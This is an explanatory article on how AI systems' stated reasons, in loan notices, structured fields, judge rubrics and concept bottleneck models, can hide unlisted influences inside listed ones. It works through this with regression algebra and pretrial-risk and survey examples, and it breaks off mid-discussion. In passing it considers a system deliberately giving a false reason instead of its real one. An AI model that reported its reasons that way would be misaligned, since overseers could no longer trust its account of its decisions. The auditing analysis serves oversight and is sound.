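# Do models hide unlisted reasons inside listed ones when the list of reasons is incomplete?

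## What is a list of reasons supposed to show, and when is it incomplete?

A lender in the United States that refuses someone credit must give the applicant its specific reasons or explain how to ask for them. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the federal rule that implements it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees the regulation, provides sample forms. Form C-1, in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, has a checklist of 23 reasons, including "length of employment", "no credit file" and "bankruptcy", followed by a line for "Other, specify".

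When the real reason is not one of the 23, the lender can write it on the last line or tick whichever listed reason is closest. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) says that lenders using artificial intelligence or other complex credit models may not do the latter. In its example, a model turns an applicant down because of her profession, but the notice gives the reason as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". Even if the lender sincerely thinks that profession matters because it predicts income, the notice would probably still fall short of the law, in the bureau's view. The bureau sees such notices as a way to expose discrimination and to let people correct mistakes or improve their standing. An applicant who reads that her income is too low might ask for a smaller loan or send in more payslips, and neither would help her.

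The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the bureau gave general reasons for the withdrawals. It wanted to issue guidance only where guidance was necessary and lowered compliance costs, it was cutting back enforcement, and it did not think anyone's reliance on the documents required it to keep them. It also objected that much of the guidance had strayed from the statutes, but the circular was not among its examples. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

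The circular had never been binding, however, and its central point came from the regulation itself. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires a statement of reasons to be specific and to give the principal ones. Under Appendix C, a lender whose real factors are missing from the form does not comply by "simply checking the closest identifiable factor listed". The rule therefore remained in force when the bureau withdrew its guidance on applying it to AI.

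Two amendments in 2026 also left it in place. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page summarises both. The April rule ended liability for neutral practices with unequal effects, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. It took effect on 21 July, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*. The May rule removed denial reasons from the data that small-business lenders report to the government, which is separate from what they tell applicants. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, still requires that the stated reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

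The same commentary describes an acceptable way of choosing which reasons to give. The lender compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average for that factor, and names the factors on which she fell furthest below average. This works well for an old-fashioned scorecard, where every factor has its own row of points, but it can only identify factors that have a row. When a system processes a whole application and learns which features to use, nobody can be sure that the factors with rows match those that influenced the decision.

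### Fixed lists in AI systems

Developers often ask AI systems for reasons in much the same form as the checklist, most plainly when they use structured reasoning fields. For example, a company that uses a language model to sort insurance claims may require every answer to have separate entries for the severity of the damage, signs of fraud, and policy coverage, followed by a decision. A reviewer can then find every refusal that cites fraud more quickly than if the reasons were written in free prose. In doing so, the reviewer treats the fields as an account of why each claim failed.

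A second kind of list is the rubric, which a grader uses to score answers. The grader is often a language model too, called a judge. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output. Some rubrics have a separate score for each of several qualities, and others use yes-or-no questions. Evaluators use the separate scores to find where an answer is weak. Developers also use them as rewards in training, where a mistake about what a score measures does more damage because the model learns to produce whatever raises the score.

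Chen and colleagues define a rubric as having criteria that are explicit, organised, separable into independent units, and verifiable. The definition doesn't require the criteria to be complete, so a rubric could meet it and still leave out a quality that affects every grade. Rubric writers do know that lists have gaps, since their survey has a category for rubrics that try to capture what users expect but never state.

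Concept bottleneck models go further and make the list part of how the model computes its output. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes two stages. First, a network labels the input, perhaps a photograph of a bird, with concepts that a person can understand, such as wing colour or beak shape. A second component then predicts the species from those labels. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) gives the defining condition, which is that the final output depends on the input only through the predicted concepts. Users can read the concepts to see what the model relied on. They can also correct a wrong concept and rerun the second stage, a property that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls intervenability.

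A concept bottleneck model's architecture forces its decision to follow from its listed concepts. Nothing forces a language model's decision to follow from the fields it has filled in, or a judge's overall grade to follow from its sub-scores. But even in a concept bottleneck model, the architecture does not settle whether there are hidden reasons, because of how completeness is defined.

### What completeness requires

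A schema is the fixed list of fields, concepts or criteria that a system must use to state its reasons. A consideration is anything that influences a decision, and it is listed if the schema names it and unlisted if not. A schema's completeness is how much of the input's information relevant to the decision is contained in the listed considerations when they are measured accurately.

Information theory offers a way to write this down. Let X be the input, C the true values of the listed considerations, and Y the decision. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) states the condition as

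I(Y;X|C) ≈ 0

The left-hand side is the mutual information between Y and X given C. It measures how much someone who already knows C would learn about Y by also seeing X. It is a difference between two amounts of uncertainty:

I(Y;X|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|X,C)

H stands for entropy, or average uncertainty, usually measured in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty about the decision that remains once the listed considerations are known, and the second is what remains once the whole input is known too. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) breaks up a closely related quantity in the same way.

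*In Defense of Information Leakage* uses reptiles as its illustration, to which we can add numbers. Suppose a collection of photographs is half lizards and half salamanders, and the schema has two concepts, "four legs" and "tail". Every animal in the collection has both, so knowing the concepts leaves lizard and salamander equally likely, and H(Y|C) is one bit. The photographs also show scales or bare skin, which is enough to tell the two apart, so H(Y|X,C) is zero. The difference is one bit, which makes the schema as incomplete as it could be for this task. Adding "scales" to the list reduces the difference to zero.

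The definition also counts a list as incomplete when one of its reasons is relevant but too broad. The CFPB gives the example of a lender that considers only references from banks and ignores those from finance companies. If the lender's form lists "insufficient credit references", someone could know whether an applicant has enough references and still be unable to predict the lender's decision, because they wouldn't know which references came from banks.

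Researchers on concept models usually take Y to be the correct label, which the model ought to predict. An auditor who wants to know why a system made a decision has to take Y to be that decision. A list of reasons can be complete under one definition of Y and incomplete under the other. For example, the typeface of an application letter may not help predict whether the loan will be repaid, so a list can omit it and still be complete for that purpose. But if the lender's model reacts to typefaces, the same list is incomplete as an account of the model.

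C also has to hold the true values of the listed considerations, not the scores that the system reports. In a concept bottleneck model, the output depends on the input only through the predicted concept scores, so once those scores are known, the input adds no information about the output. If an auditor uses the model's own scores as C, the mutual information is therefore exactly zero, whether the list is good or bad. She needs reference scores, which are measurements of the listed considerations made independently of the model under audit.

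Incomplete lists seem to be common in practice. One popular method has a language model list the concepts for a task, which saves annotation work and should produce a long list. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* points out that models built this way still tend to perform worse than ordinary networks without such a list, and infers that the lists lack information present in the input. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) notes that a missing concept and a badly specified second stage both lower performance. A model might have every concept it needs but combine them by the wrong rule.

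### What happens to an unlisted consideration

A system may ignore information outside the schema, even when that information would help to settle a case. Its reported reasons are then not misleading, but it is less accurate. A concept model with no access to scales, for example, will be bad at identifying reptiles. The loss of accuracy is sometimes acceptable, and a lender might be glad that its model ignores typefaces.

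An unlisted reason may also affect the decision in a way the auditor can detect. If two applicants have the same listed scores but only one gets the loan, the auditor can see that the scores do not explain the difference. The part of a decision that the reported scores do not explain is called the residual. It also includes chance (a language model may answer the same question differently the second time) and the effects of any wrong assumption the auditor has made about how the scores combine. A large residual is therefore a warning sign, but the auditor cannot tell from it alone what the cause is. This is still a fairly good way for a list to fail, because an overseer can see roughly how incomplete the report is.

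The remaining possibility is absorption, in which the influence of an unlisted consideration is reported as the influence of a listed one. For example, the influence of profession might be reported as the influence of income. This shrinks the residual and makes the report look more complete than it is. Absorption can also be partial, leaving some of the unlisted consideration's influence in the residual.

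Absorption takes three forms. The first is misattributed weight, where the scores are accurate but an auditor who fits a regression (an equation that gives each score a weight) credits a listed consideration with the effect of an unlisted one. Econometricians call this error omitted variable bias. The second is a contaminated score, where an unlisted consideration changes the score reported for a listed one, as when a judge gives a neatly formatted answer extra marks for accuracy. The corresponding fault in concept models is called leakage. The third is a shifting weight, where the scores are accurate but the weight given to a listed consideration depends on an unlisted one, as when a lender counts income for more if the applicant is a doctor.

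None of this implies an intention to conceal. Where the fault is misattributed weight, the system may have reported every score correctly, and the error is in the auditor's arithmetic. A judge that marks up neat answers may not distinguish neatness from accuracy, in which case it has no second reason to hide. Deliberate concealment requires a system to represent its real reason and give another because the real one would be unwelcome. Absorption can produce identical reports with or without deceit, so a report alone cannot show whether it was deliberate. For some purposes the distinction hardly matters, since the passage in Appendix C about ticking the closest factor concerns which factors the lender used, not its motives, and the applicant with the useless payslips is just as badly served in both cases.

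### A loan model with one field

An invented example makes these differences exact. A lender's model gives each loan application a score y, and a higher score means a better chance of getting the loan. Its schema has a single field, repayment ability (c). The model also responds to the formality of the applicant's letter (u), which has no field in the schema.

Both quantities are on a standardised scale, so that each has an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. An applicant with c = 1 is one standard deviation above the average in repayment ability. The correlation between the two is 0.5: applicants who are one standard deviation better at repaying write letters that are, on average, half a standard deviation more formal. The model's actual rule is

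y = 2c + u

The score rises by 2 for each extra unit of repayment ability and by 1 for each extra unit of formality, with the other held fixed. The lender and the auditor do not know this rule, but they see the scores y and whatever the model enters in its one field.

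## How does an omitted reason inflate the weight of a listed one?

Suppose the model fills in its one field accurately, so the score it reports is the applicant's true repayment ability. An auditor fits a line to several thousand decisions by least squares, which chooses the weight on c that minimizes the sum of the squared prediction errors. Her calculation is correct, but she gets a weight of 2.5, although the model's rule uses a weight of 2.

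The extra 0.5 comes from the formality of the letters. Applicants with c = 1 also have an average formality of 0.5, so their scores average 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, while applicants with c = 0 average zero. The auditor has no column for formality, so she attributes the whole difference to repayment ability, and the extra 0.5 is misattributed weight.

### Deriving the bias

For any rule with one listed and one unlisted consideration, write

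y = βc + γu

where β is the true weight of the listed consideration and γ is the effect of the unlisted one. Next, describe how the unlisted consideration varies with the listed one:

u = δc + v

Here δ is the slope from a regression of u on c, and v is whatever part of u that regression leaves over. Least squares guarantees that v has no correlation with c. Putting the second equation into the first gives

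y = (β + γδ)c + γv

An auditor who regresses y on c alone treats γv as error. Because v is uncorrelated with c, this error does not affect the slope she estimates, which is β + γδ. The extra γδ is the omitted variable bias, the effect of the omitted variable times its slope on the listed one. In the loan example it is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

The estimate is too high if γ and δ have the same sign and too low if they have opposite signs. If the lender's model had subtracted one point for each unit of formality, the auditor would have found a weight of 1.5. If it had subtracted five, she would have found −0.5 and might have accused the lender of penalising people for being able to repay.

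If either factor is zero, the bias is zero. When formality has no correlation with repayment ability, the auditor gets the right weight, 2, and all of formality's influence goes into the residual. She can measure the residual with R², the share of the variation in y that her line accounts for. In the original example, the variance of y is 7 (4 from repayment ability, 1 from formality and 2 from the correlation between them). The line accounts for 2.5² = 6.25 of it, so R² is 0.89. The other 11% is the sign that something is missing.

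The warning fades as the error grows:

| Correlation of formality with repayment ability | Estimated weight (true weight 2) | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.00 |

In the bottom row, the auditor's model fits perfectly, but the weight it estimates is 1.5 times the true one. A high R² is therefore poor evidence that a list is complete.

Even when there is a residual, comparing it with the listed score won't help the auditor, because least squares makes the two uncorrelated. In the original example, the residual has a correlation of 0.87 with formality, but she will find that only if she thinks to measure formality.

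With several listed fields, the same derivation works if δ becomes a set of slopes, one for each field, from a regression of u on all the fields together. Each field's estimated weight is then off by γ times its slope. Suppose the schema gains a second field, length of employment, which has no effect on the model's score. If repayment ability, length of employment and formality all correlate with one another at 0.5, both slopes are one third. The auditor finds weights of 2.33 for repayment ability and 0.33 for length of employment, so length of employment wrongly appears to be a minor reason.

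A field can pick up a false weight even if it isn't correlated with the omitted variable. If length of employment has no correlation with formality but a correlation of 0.5 with repayment ability, the slopes are 0.67 for repayment ability and −0.33 for length of employment. The auditor would report that the model marks people down for staying in a job.

An omitted influence can spread like this, so checking fields one at a time may not reveal it. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) defines a proxy for a trait as a part of a linear model that correlates closely with the trait and accounts for enough of the variation in the output. That part can be a mixture, such as 70% of one input's contribution and all of another's, and it can meet both conditions even when no single input does.

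### Race in New York's pretrial predictions

The best-documented example of the formula involves race. American courts use algorithms to predict whether a defendant will miss a court date if released before trial. Yang and Dobbie, in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (2020), reviewed eight widely used criminal-justice algorithms and found that all of them leave race out. They distinguish direct effects of race from proxy effects. A direct effect is a difference in predicted risk between two people who are alike in everything but race. A proxy effect is the additional weight that other inputs gain when race is missing, which is γδ in the formula.

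In an example with 100 invented defendants, 50 Black and 50 white, 80% of the Black defendants and 30% of the white defendants have a criminal record. When the regression includes race, a record adds 54.1 percentage points to the predicted risk of missing court, and being Black adds 33.0 points. When the regression leaves out race, a record adds 70.7 points.

The formula accounts for the rise from 0.541 to 0.707. Of the 55 people with a record, 40 are Black, and of the 45 without one, 10 are, so the slope of race on having a record is 0.727 − 0.222, or about 0.505. Multiplying this by 0.330 gives 0.167, which matches the rise apart from rounding. The increase applies to everyone with a record, including white defendants, but more Black defendants have records.

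Yang and Dobbie then analyzed 264,379 real cases of Black and white men who were arraigned in New York City between 2008 and 2013 and released before trial. They chose inputs similar to those in the Public Safety Assessment, a common pretrial tool, and every input correlated with race. With the other inputs held fixed, Black defendants were 3.5 percentage points more likely than white defendants to miss court.

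Leaving race out changed the weights in the directions that the sign rule predicts. The reduction in predicted risk for a drink-driving charge grew from 6.4 points to 7.2, because such charges were more common among white defendants (12% against 4%). Ten extra years of age lowered predicted risk by 2.8 points instead of 2.6. The weight on earlier failures to appear, perhaps the most obvious predictor, barely changed from 2.4 points per failure.

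These changes are small, and R² fell only from 0.045 to 0.043 when race was omitted. Nobody could have detected the omission from the fit, because missing a court date depends on so many unrecorded factors that leaving out one more variable makes no visible difference to the residual.

### Putting the variable in, then averaging it out

Yang and Dobbie propose two corrected algorithms, one of which, "colorblinding-inputs," follows a method from Pope and Sydnor's *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (2011). Pope and Sydnor developed it for cases where the law forbids a variable that correlates with other useful variables. The analyst first fits the model with the forbidden variable included, so that the other weights are free of proxy effects. She then makes predictions with those weights, but gives everyone the population's average value of the forbidden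 variable.

In the loan example, regressing y on both c and u (formality) fits the data exactly, with weights of 2 and 1. Dropping formality after this fit means replacing u with its average, which is zero, so the prediction for every applicant becomes 2c. Dropping formality before fitting gives 2.5c instead.

Actuaries apply the same idea to insurance prices, and their version works for nonlinear models. They call the price from a model without the protected trait as an input the "unawareness price". *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) points out that this price still contains an implicit estimate of the trait. In the loan example, the corresponding estimate is the expected formality given c, 0.5c, which is added to 2c to give the expected score given c. The "discrimination-free price" replaces the estimate with an average that is the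 same for everyone. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) notes that the two prices coincide if the trait adds no information about claims beyond the permitted variables, which is the case γ = 0.

The other algorithm, "minorities-as-whites", estimates the weights from white defendants alone and applies them to everybody. Yang and Dobbie suggest it for cases where police bias may have distorted the records of Black defendants but not those of white ones. They simulated releasing the lowest-risk defendants under each approach:

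| Algorithm | Black share of those released, if half are released | Black share, if 70% are released | Missed-court rate, if half are released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race included | 63.61% | 69.01% | 8.35% |
| Race left out | 69.49% | 71.83% | 8.38% |
| Race averaged out | 70.40% | 72.20% | 8.40% |
| Weights from white defendants only | 70.29% | 71.75% | 8.42% |

Yang and Dobbie call the reduction in Black detention substantial. With half of defendants released, they estimate that averaging race out would free about 3,500 more Black defendants citywide over the five years and lead to 76 more missed appearances. But most of the increase in the Black share comes from simply leaving race out, which raises it by almost six points. Averaging race out adds less than one more. At a 70% release rate, the white-only algorithm does slightly worse than leaving race out. The proxy effects are small here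 because γ is small. Once the other inputs are in the regression, race adds only 3.5 points.

### Objections to the remedy

The obvious legal objection is that the method uses race, even if its purpose is to ignore race. The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz list such models among possible remedies in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020), but note that the procedure itself explicitly discriminates by group. Yang and Dobbie reply that the analyst uses race only to estimate the weights, and that no defendant's prediction depends on his own race. They add that American courts do not treat every official use of race as suspect and have allowed the census to ask about it. They made this argument before the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in Students for Fair Admissions, which ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina,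 and it is harder to predict how a court would receive the argument now.

A more basic obstacle is that lenders often have no data on race to put into the regression, because Regulation B generally forbids them to ask for it. Yang and Dobbie acknowledge this and think the rule should change. But an auditor interested in the formality of letters can score the letters herself.

The legal scholar Talia Gillis raises a technical objection. She tried the method with the lasso, a form of regression that drops inputs that add little to its predictions. The lasso kept race in some training samples and dropped it in others, so the correction depended on which sample was drawn. In response, Yang and Dobbie suggest first subtracting from each input the part that race predicts, then giving the algorithm only the remainder.

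This recovers the right weight in a linear model, but it causes a problem if the predictions also use the adjusted inputs. Among the 100 invented defendants, the input for a Black man with a record would be 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and for a white man with a record it would be 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The two men would then get different predictions because of their race, which the method was supposed to prevent. Yang and Dobbie themselves say that machine learning needs more work here.

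Correlated inputs can mislead an auditor even without the lasso. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) considers two inputs that are identical to each other and to the outcome. Ridge regression, which favours small weights, gives either input a weight of 1 when it is alone and 0.5 when both are present. An auditor who takes a drop in weight as the sign of a proxy will conclude that whichever input she started with is a proxy for the other. She can tell which one matters only from knowledge of the subject. For the same reason, measuring formality would barely help the loan auditor if formality and repayment ability were almost perfectly correlated.

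Adding a variable is sometimes a mistake. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) examines whether New York police frisked Black and Hispanic pedestrians more often than their risk of carrying a weapon warranted. A regression that controls for everything on record includes variables that correlate with race but are unrelated to risk, so it can hide the disparity it is meant to measure. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) shows that leaving out a variable can improve predictions of the real outcome when the recorded outcome is a flawed stand-in for it.

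These two warnings apply less strongly to an audit of an AI system. The auditor wants to know what affects the model's decision, and she observes that decision directly rather than through a proxy. Her regression should include anything in the input that affects the decision, whether or not the model should have considered it.

### How far the analogy goes

Yang and Dobbie stress that the formula is a mechanical relationship between regressions with and without a variable, and holds whether or not the weights describe causes. So it applies whenever someone regresses an AI system's decisions on the scores in its report. A company that regresses a judge's overall grades on its sub-scores to learn which qualities count most risks giving a listed quality some of the weight of an omitted one.

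In New York, the biased weights are part of the algorithm and help determine who goes home. But in the loan example, the lender's model still uses a weight of 2, and only the auditor's description is wrong. If the lender replaced its model with her equation, the error would affect applicants, and someone with c = 1 and a letter of average formality would score 2.5 instead of 2.

Her weight of 2.5 still gives the best linear prediction of an applicant's score from repayment ability alone. It beats the corrected rule, 2c, whose R² is only 0.86. Her mistake is to read 2.5 as the amount the score would rise if an applicant became better at repaying but wrote the same letter. An applicant deciding what to improve needs that amount, which is the corrected weight of 2.

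For the same reason, an auditor should use the fitting step of Pope and Sydnor's remedy but not the averaging step. They want a new rule that doesn't use the forbidden variable, while she wants to describe the lender's existing rule. The fitting step gives her a weight of 2 for repayment ability and 1 for formality. If she then averaged formality out and published 2c as the explanation of the lender's decisions, the weight for repayment ability would be right, but the explanation would leave out formality.

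The two cases differ most in what the analyst knows at the start. Yang and Dobbie knew which variable was missing and had a record of it for every defendant, so they could run the regression with and without it and compare the results. The loan auditor may never have thought of formality, and without a measurement of it she can't correct the weight. At best, she can work out how strong an unnamed influence would have to be to change her conclusion.

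But she has a cleaner outcome to work with, because a model's score depends only on its input and perhaps some randomness in sampling. An unexplained 11% therefore deserves an investigation in a way that New York's unexplained 95% does not. She can also change the letter and run the same application again, which nobody can do with a defendant.

All of this assumes that the listed scores are accurate, which is doubtful even in New York. If police arrest Black men more readily for the same conduct, a criminal record partly reflects policing, and averaging race out of the regression does not correct for that. Yang and Dobbie know of no systematic way to do so and recommend looking for better inputs. An AI system's reported scores can have the same defect, and the error is then in the report as well as in the auditor's regression.

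## How can a listed score itself carry an unlisted reason?

Suppose the lender replaces its model with a new one. The new model doesn't enter the applicant's true repayment ability in its one field. It enters a score that also rises by half a point for each extra unit of formality in the letter, and it doubles that score to reach its decision:

s = c + 0.5u

y = 2s

Putting the first equation into the second gives y = 2c + u, which is the old model's rule. Every applicant gets the same result as before, so nobody could distinguish the two models using only applications and decisions.

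In this case, though, when the auditor regresses y on s, she gets a weight of 2 and an R² of exactly 1, so there is no residual to make her suspicious. If she thinks of formality anyway, scores the letters herself and adds u to the regression, least squares gives formality a weight of zero, because s already predicts every decision perfectly. Adding formality corrected her estimate when the score was accurate, but here it leads her to conclude that formality has no effect, even though an applicant who makes her letter one unit more formal still gains a full point.

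The general form of the measurement equation is

s = c + λu + e

where λ is the amount by which the reported score moves for each unit of the unlisted consideration when the true value c stays the same, and e is random noise. The score is contaminated if λ is anything other than zero. The auditor's weight of 2 is correct as a description of what the model does with s. Her mistake is to believe the name on the field.

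Checking the score against the truth may not alarm her either. If she obtains reference scores for repayment ability, the model's scores will correlate with them at 0.945, which most people who validate measurements would consider very good. To see the problem, she has to regress s on c and u together, which gives weights of 1 on c and 0.5 on u.

### The absorbed share

A model can also route only part of an influence through a listed score. Let its rule be

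y = bs + gu

where b is the weight of the reported score and g is whatever effect formality has on the decision directly. Raising u by one unit, with c unchanged, raises s by λ. This raises the decision by λb, and the direct effect adds g. The share of formality's influence that appears under the name of repayment ability is therefore

absorbed share = λb / (λb + g)

The fraction is the shift in the score when u changes, times the score's weight in the decision, divided by u's total effect on the decision. In the new loan model this is (0.5 × 2) / 1, or 100%.

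All four of the models below follow the rule y = 2c + u, and only their reports differ:

| λ | Decision rule | R² using s alone | Weight on formality once s is in the regression | Absorbed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | y = 2s + u | 0.89 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.25 | y = 2s + 0.5u | 0.98 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.5 | y = 2s | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.75 | y = 2s − 0.5u | 0.99 | −0.5 | 150% |

In the bottom row, the score rises too much with formality and the decision rule subtracts the excess. The auditor would report that the lender penalises formal letters, when it actually rewards them. If the two effects cancelled completely, the total effect would be zero and the share would be undefined, even though the score would still be contaminated.

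Path analysis, which the geneticist Sewall Wright developed, multiplies the effects along a chain of variables. *Using Wright's rules and a DAG to compute the bias* (2020) applies this rule to imperfect measurements (a DAG is a diagram of which variables affect which). If the true effect is 0.6, the measured cause correlates with the real cause at 0.9, and the measured outcome correlates with the real outcome at 0.8, the expected estimate is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 0.43.

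In statistics, mediation analysis splits an effect into a part that passes through an intermediate variable and a part that doesn't. The split is valid only under fairly demanding assumptions. One is that formality varies independently of everything else that matters. It doesn't in existing letters, since better borrowers write more formally, but the auditor can rewrite those letters to vary their formality, provided the rewriting doesn't change the evidence about repayment ability.

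Rewriting the letters doesn't help estimate the link between the score and the decision. If spelling mistakes lower the reported score and also count against the applicant directly, the regression attributes some of the effect of spelling to s, as the omitted variable formula shows. This makes the estimates of b and the absorbed share too high. The problem is worse if the rewriting changes such a factor, for example by making the letters longer. The formula also assumes that b is the same at every level of formality, so it fails when there is a shifting weight.

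The number in the field must also be the number the decision uses. Suppose the new model computes c + 0.5u internally and doubles it to make the decision, but records the undoubled score with random error of variance 0.25. Regressing y on the recorded score and on formality gives weights of 1.5 and 0.5. The auditor would put the absorbed share at 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.5), or 60%, even though all the influence passes through the internal score.

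Even if the copy is perfect, a model might reach its decision first, by the rule y = 2c + u, and then fill in the field with half of the result. The data would be identical to the new model's, but editing the field would not change the decision, because the model would already have made it. The auditor's 100% would then describe only how the report accounts for formality, not how formality affected the decision.

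### Noisy proxies and contaminated ones

In economics, a proxy is a measurable variable that stands in for an unmeasurable one. Bollinger and Minier (2015), in *On the Robustness of Coefficient Estimates to the Inclusion of Proxy Variables*, give the example of economic growth studies, which often use literacy rates or school enrolment as proxies for human capital, roughly the skills of a country's workforce. An AI system's reported score is likewise a proxy for the true value of a listed consideration.

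Most of the classic work on proxies is about whether a bad proxy with random errors is better than none. Suppose the auditor goes back to the old model, with its accurate field, and measures formality so crudely that half the variance of her measure is noise. Without the measure, she gets a weight of 2.5 on repayment ability. With it, she gets 2.29, which is closer to the true weight of 2. McCallum (1972), in *Relative Asymptotic Bias from Errors of Omission and Measurement*, and Wickens (1972), in *A Note on the Use of Proxy Variables*, showed that this improvement holds generally. As Aigner (1974), in *MSE dominance of least squares with errors-of-observation*, summarises their result, anyone who wants the smallest bias in large samples should always use the proxy, however poor. Bollinger and Minier add that, with several proxies for the same thing, including all of them in the regression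 distorts the other weights least.

But the improvement may be small. *Poorly Measured Confounders* (2023) warns that adding a noisy variable to a regression often removes little of the bias, and recommends making that variable the outcome instead, where noise does less damage. If the auditor regresses her crude formality measure on repayment ability, the expected slope is 0.5, which is correct no matter how noisy the measure is.

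All of this advice depends on assumptions about the error in a proxy. Bollinger and Minier assume that the error is uncorrelated with the other variables in the regression and with anything else that affects the outcome, and they acknowledge that these are important restrictions. They mean that the proxy must contain no information about the outcome except as a measure of the thing it stands for. The error in the contaminated field is 0.5u, which violates one of these assumptions whether or not the auditor includes formality in her regression. The error is correlated with formality, which is another variable in the regression if she includes it and an omitted influence on the outcome if she doesn't.

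Random error and contamination can mislead the auditor in opposite directions. Suppose the old model uses true repayment ability, but the reported score contains random error with variance 0.75, giving it the same overall variance as the contaminated score. R² would fall to 0.51. If the auditor then added formality, its estimated weight would be 1.5, above the true value of 1, because formality would stand in for some of the repayment ability hidden by the error. She would suspect formality too much, whereas with the contaminated score she doesn't suspect it at all.

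Pratt and Krasker (1986), in *Bounding the Effects of Proxy Variables on Regression Coefficients*, drop the assumption of harmless errors. They start from a lower limit on the correlation between the proxy and the true variable, and derive intervals that must contain the true weights whatever else the proxy correlates with. These intervals can be very wide. If the loan auditor knows only that the new model's score has a correlation of at least 0.945 with true repayment ability, she can conclude no more than that the weight of formality, with true repayment ability held fixed, lies between −2.3 and 1, which leaves open whether formal letters help or hurt.

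### Justification bias in reports of disability

To study how much poor health drives people out of work, many labour economists measure health by asking people whether a health problem limits the work they can do. They have argued for decades about whether this score is contaminated. *Work Disability, Work, and Justification Bias in Europe and the U.S* (2009) defines justification bias as the tendency of people without work to justify not working by describing a given health problem as more limiting than working people would. If they do this, a regression of employment on reported health will overstate the importance of health. Some people it counts as too ill to work may have left for another reason, such as a generous pension. As with the model that decides first and fills in its field afterwards, the outcome affects the score.

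Self-reports could be replaced with a more objective measure, such as a list of diagnoses, but this would be a noisy proxy for the kind of health that matters, because a diagnosis may be only weakly related to whether someone can do a particular job. Bound (1991), in *Self-Reported Versus Objective Measures of Health in Retirement Models*, built a model that included both kinds of measure and showed the biases that could come from using either, or from using one to correct the other. The data alone could not settle the model, so Bound added outside information about the validity of self-reports. The results confirmed the concerns about both kinds of measure.

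Later researchers tested for the bias directly. Black, Johnston and Suziedelyte (2017), in *Justification bias in self-reported disability*, used a large survey in which interviewers asked people the same disability question near the beginning and again near the end, with questions in between that drew attention to their jobs and welfare benefits. The researchers compared each person's two answers and found a bias too large to ignore. *Work Disability, Work, and Justification Bias* used anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of fictional people's health problems. Everyone rates the same fictional people, so differences in the ratings show differences in how people use the scale. The study found that use of the scale varied between countries, partly with the generosity of social insurance, and found significant evidence of justification bias.

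Other results are more reassuring about self-reported health. *How Large is the Bias in Self-Reported Disability?* (Benítez-Silva, Buchinsky and colleagues, 2004) tested the common suspicion that people exaggerate their disabilities and found no statistical grounds for rejecting the self-reported measure. *Health Problems as Determinants of Retirement* (Dwyer and Mitchell, 1998) found that men in poor overall health expected to retire one to two years earlier, and that the effect persisted after correcting for possible bias in self-rated health. But *Health, Economic Resources, and the Work Decisions of Older Men* (Bound, Stinebrickner and Waidmann) treated reported disability as an imperfect sign of an unobserved state of health, and its estimates of the effect of health differed greatly from those obtained in the usual way.

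These findings conflict less than they seem to. Dwyer and Mitchell show that health affects retirement plans, which can be true even if people exaggerate somewhat in their reports. A test that fails to reject the self-reports may have been too weak to detect the bias. Asking the same question twice in one interview is the most convincing design, because a person's health hardly changes in between. But it captures only the extra bias that the reminders produce, not any exaggeration already in the first answer. So the bias probably exists, but its size is much less certain.

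### Included-variable bias in New York police stops

The loan auditor wrongly ruled out formality as an influence because she controlled for the contaminated score. The legal scholar Ian Ayres calls this error included-variable bias, which occurs when a regression understates an influence because it controls for something it shouldn't.

His example is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its Black employees, and the Court found that the diploma had little to do with doing the job well. The supplement to *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions* presents a small model of this policy. An employee with a diploma has a chance of promotion equal to her percentile of experience, and an employee without one has no chance. Suppose 70% of white employees and 30% of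 Black employees have diplomas. On average, 35% of the white employees and 15% of the Black employees get promoted. A regression that controls only for experience shows a gap of 20 percentage points. If the analyst also controls for the diploma correctly, the gap disappears, so the regression describes the company's decisions perfectly but doesn't show the harm that the case was about.

*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2019), a later version of the New York frisking study discussed above, looked for this error in records of 2.2 million pedestrian stops between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The odds of a frisk were about 1.7 times as high for Black and Hispanic people as for white people. When the researchers controlled for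 everything on record before the frisk, the ratio fell to about 1.2, and a reader might have concluded that most of the gap had an innocent explanation.

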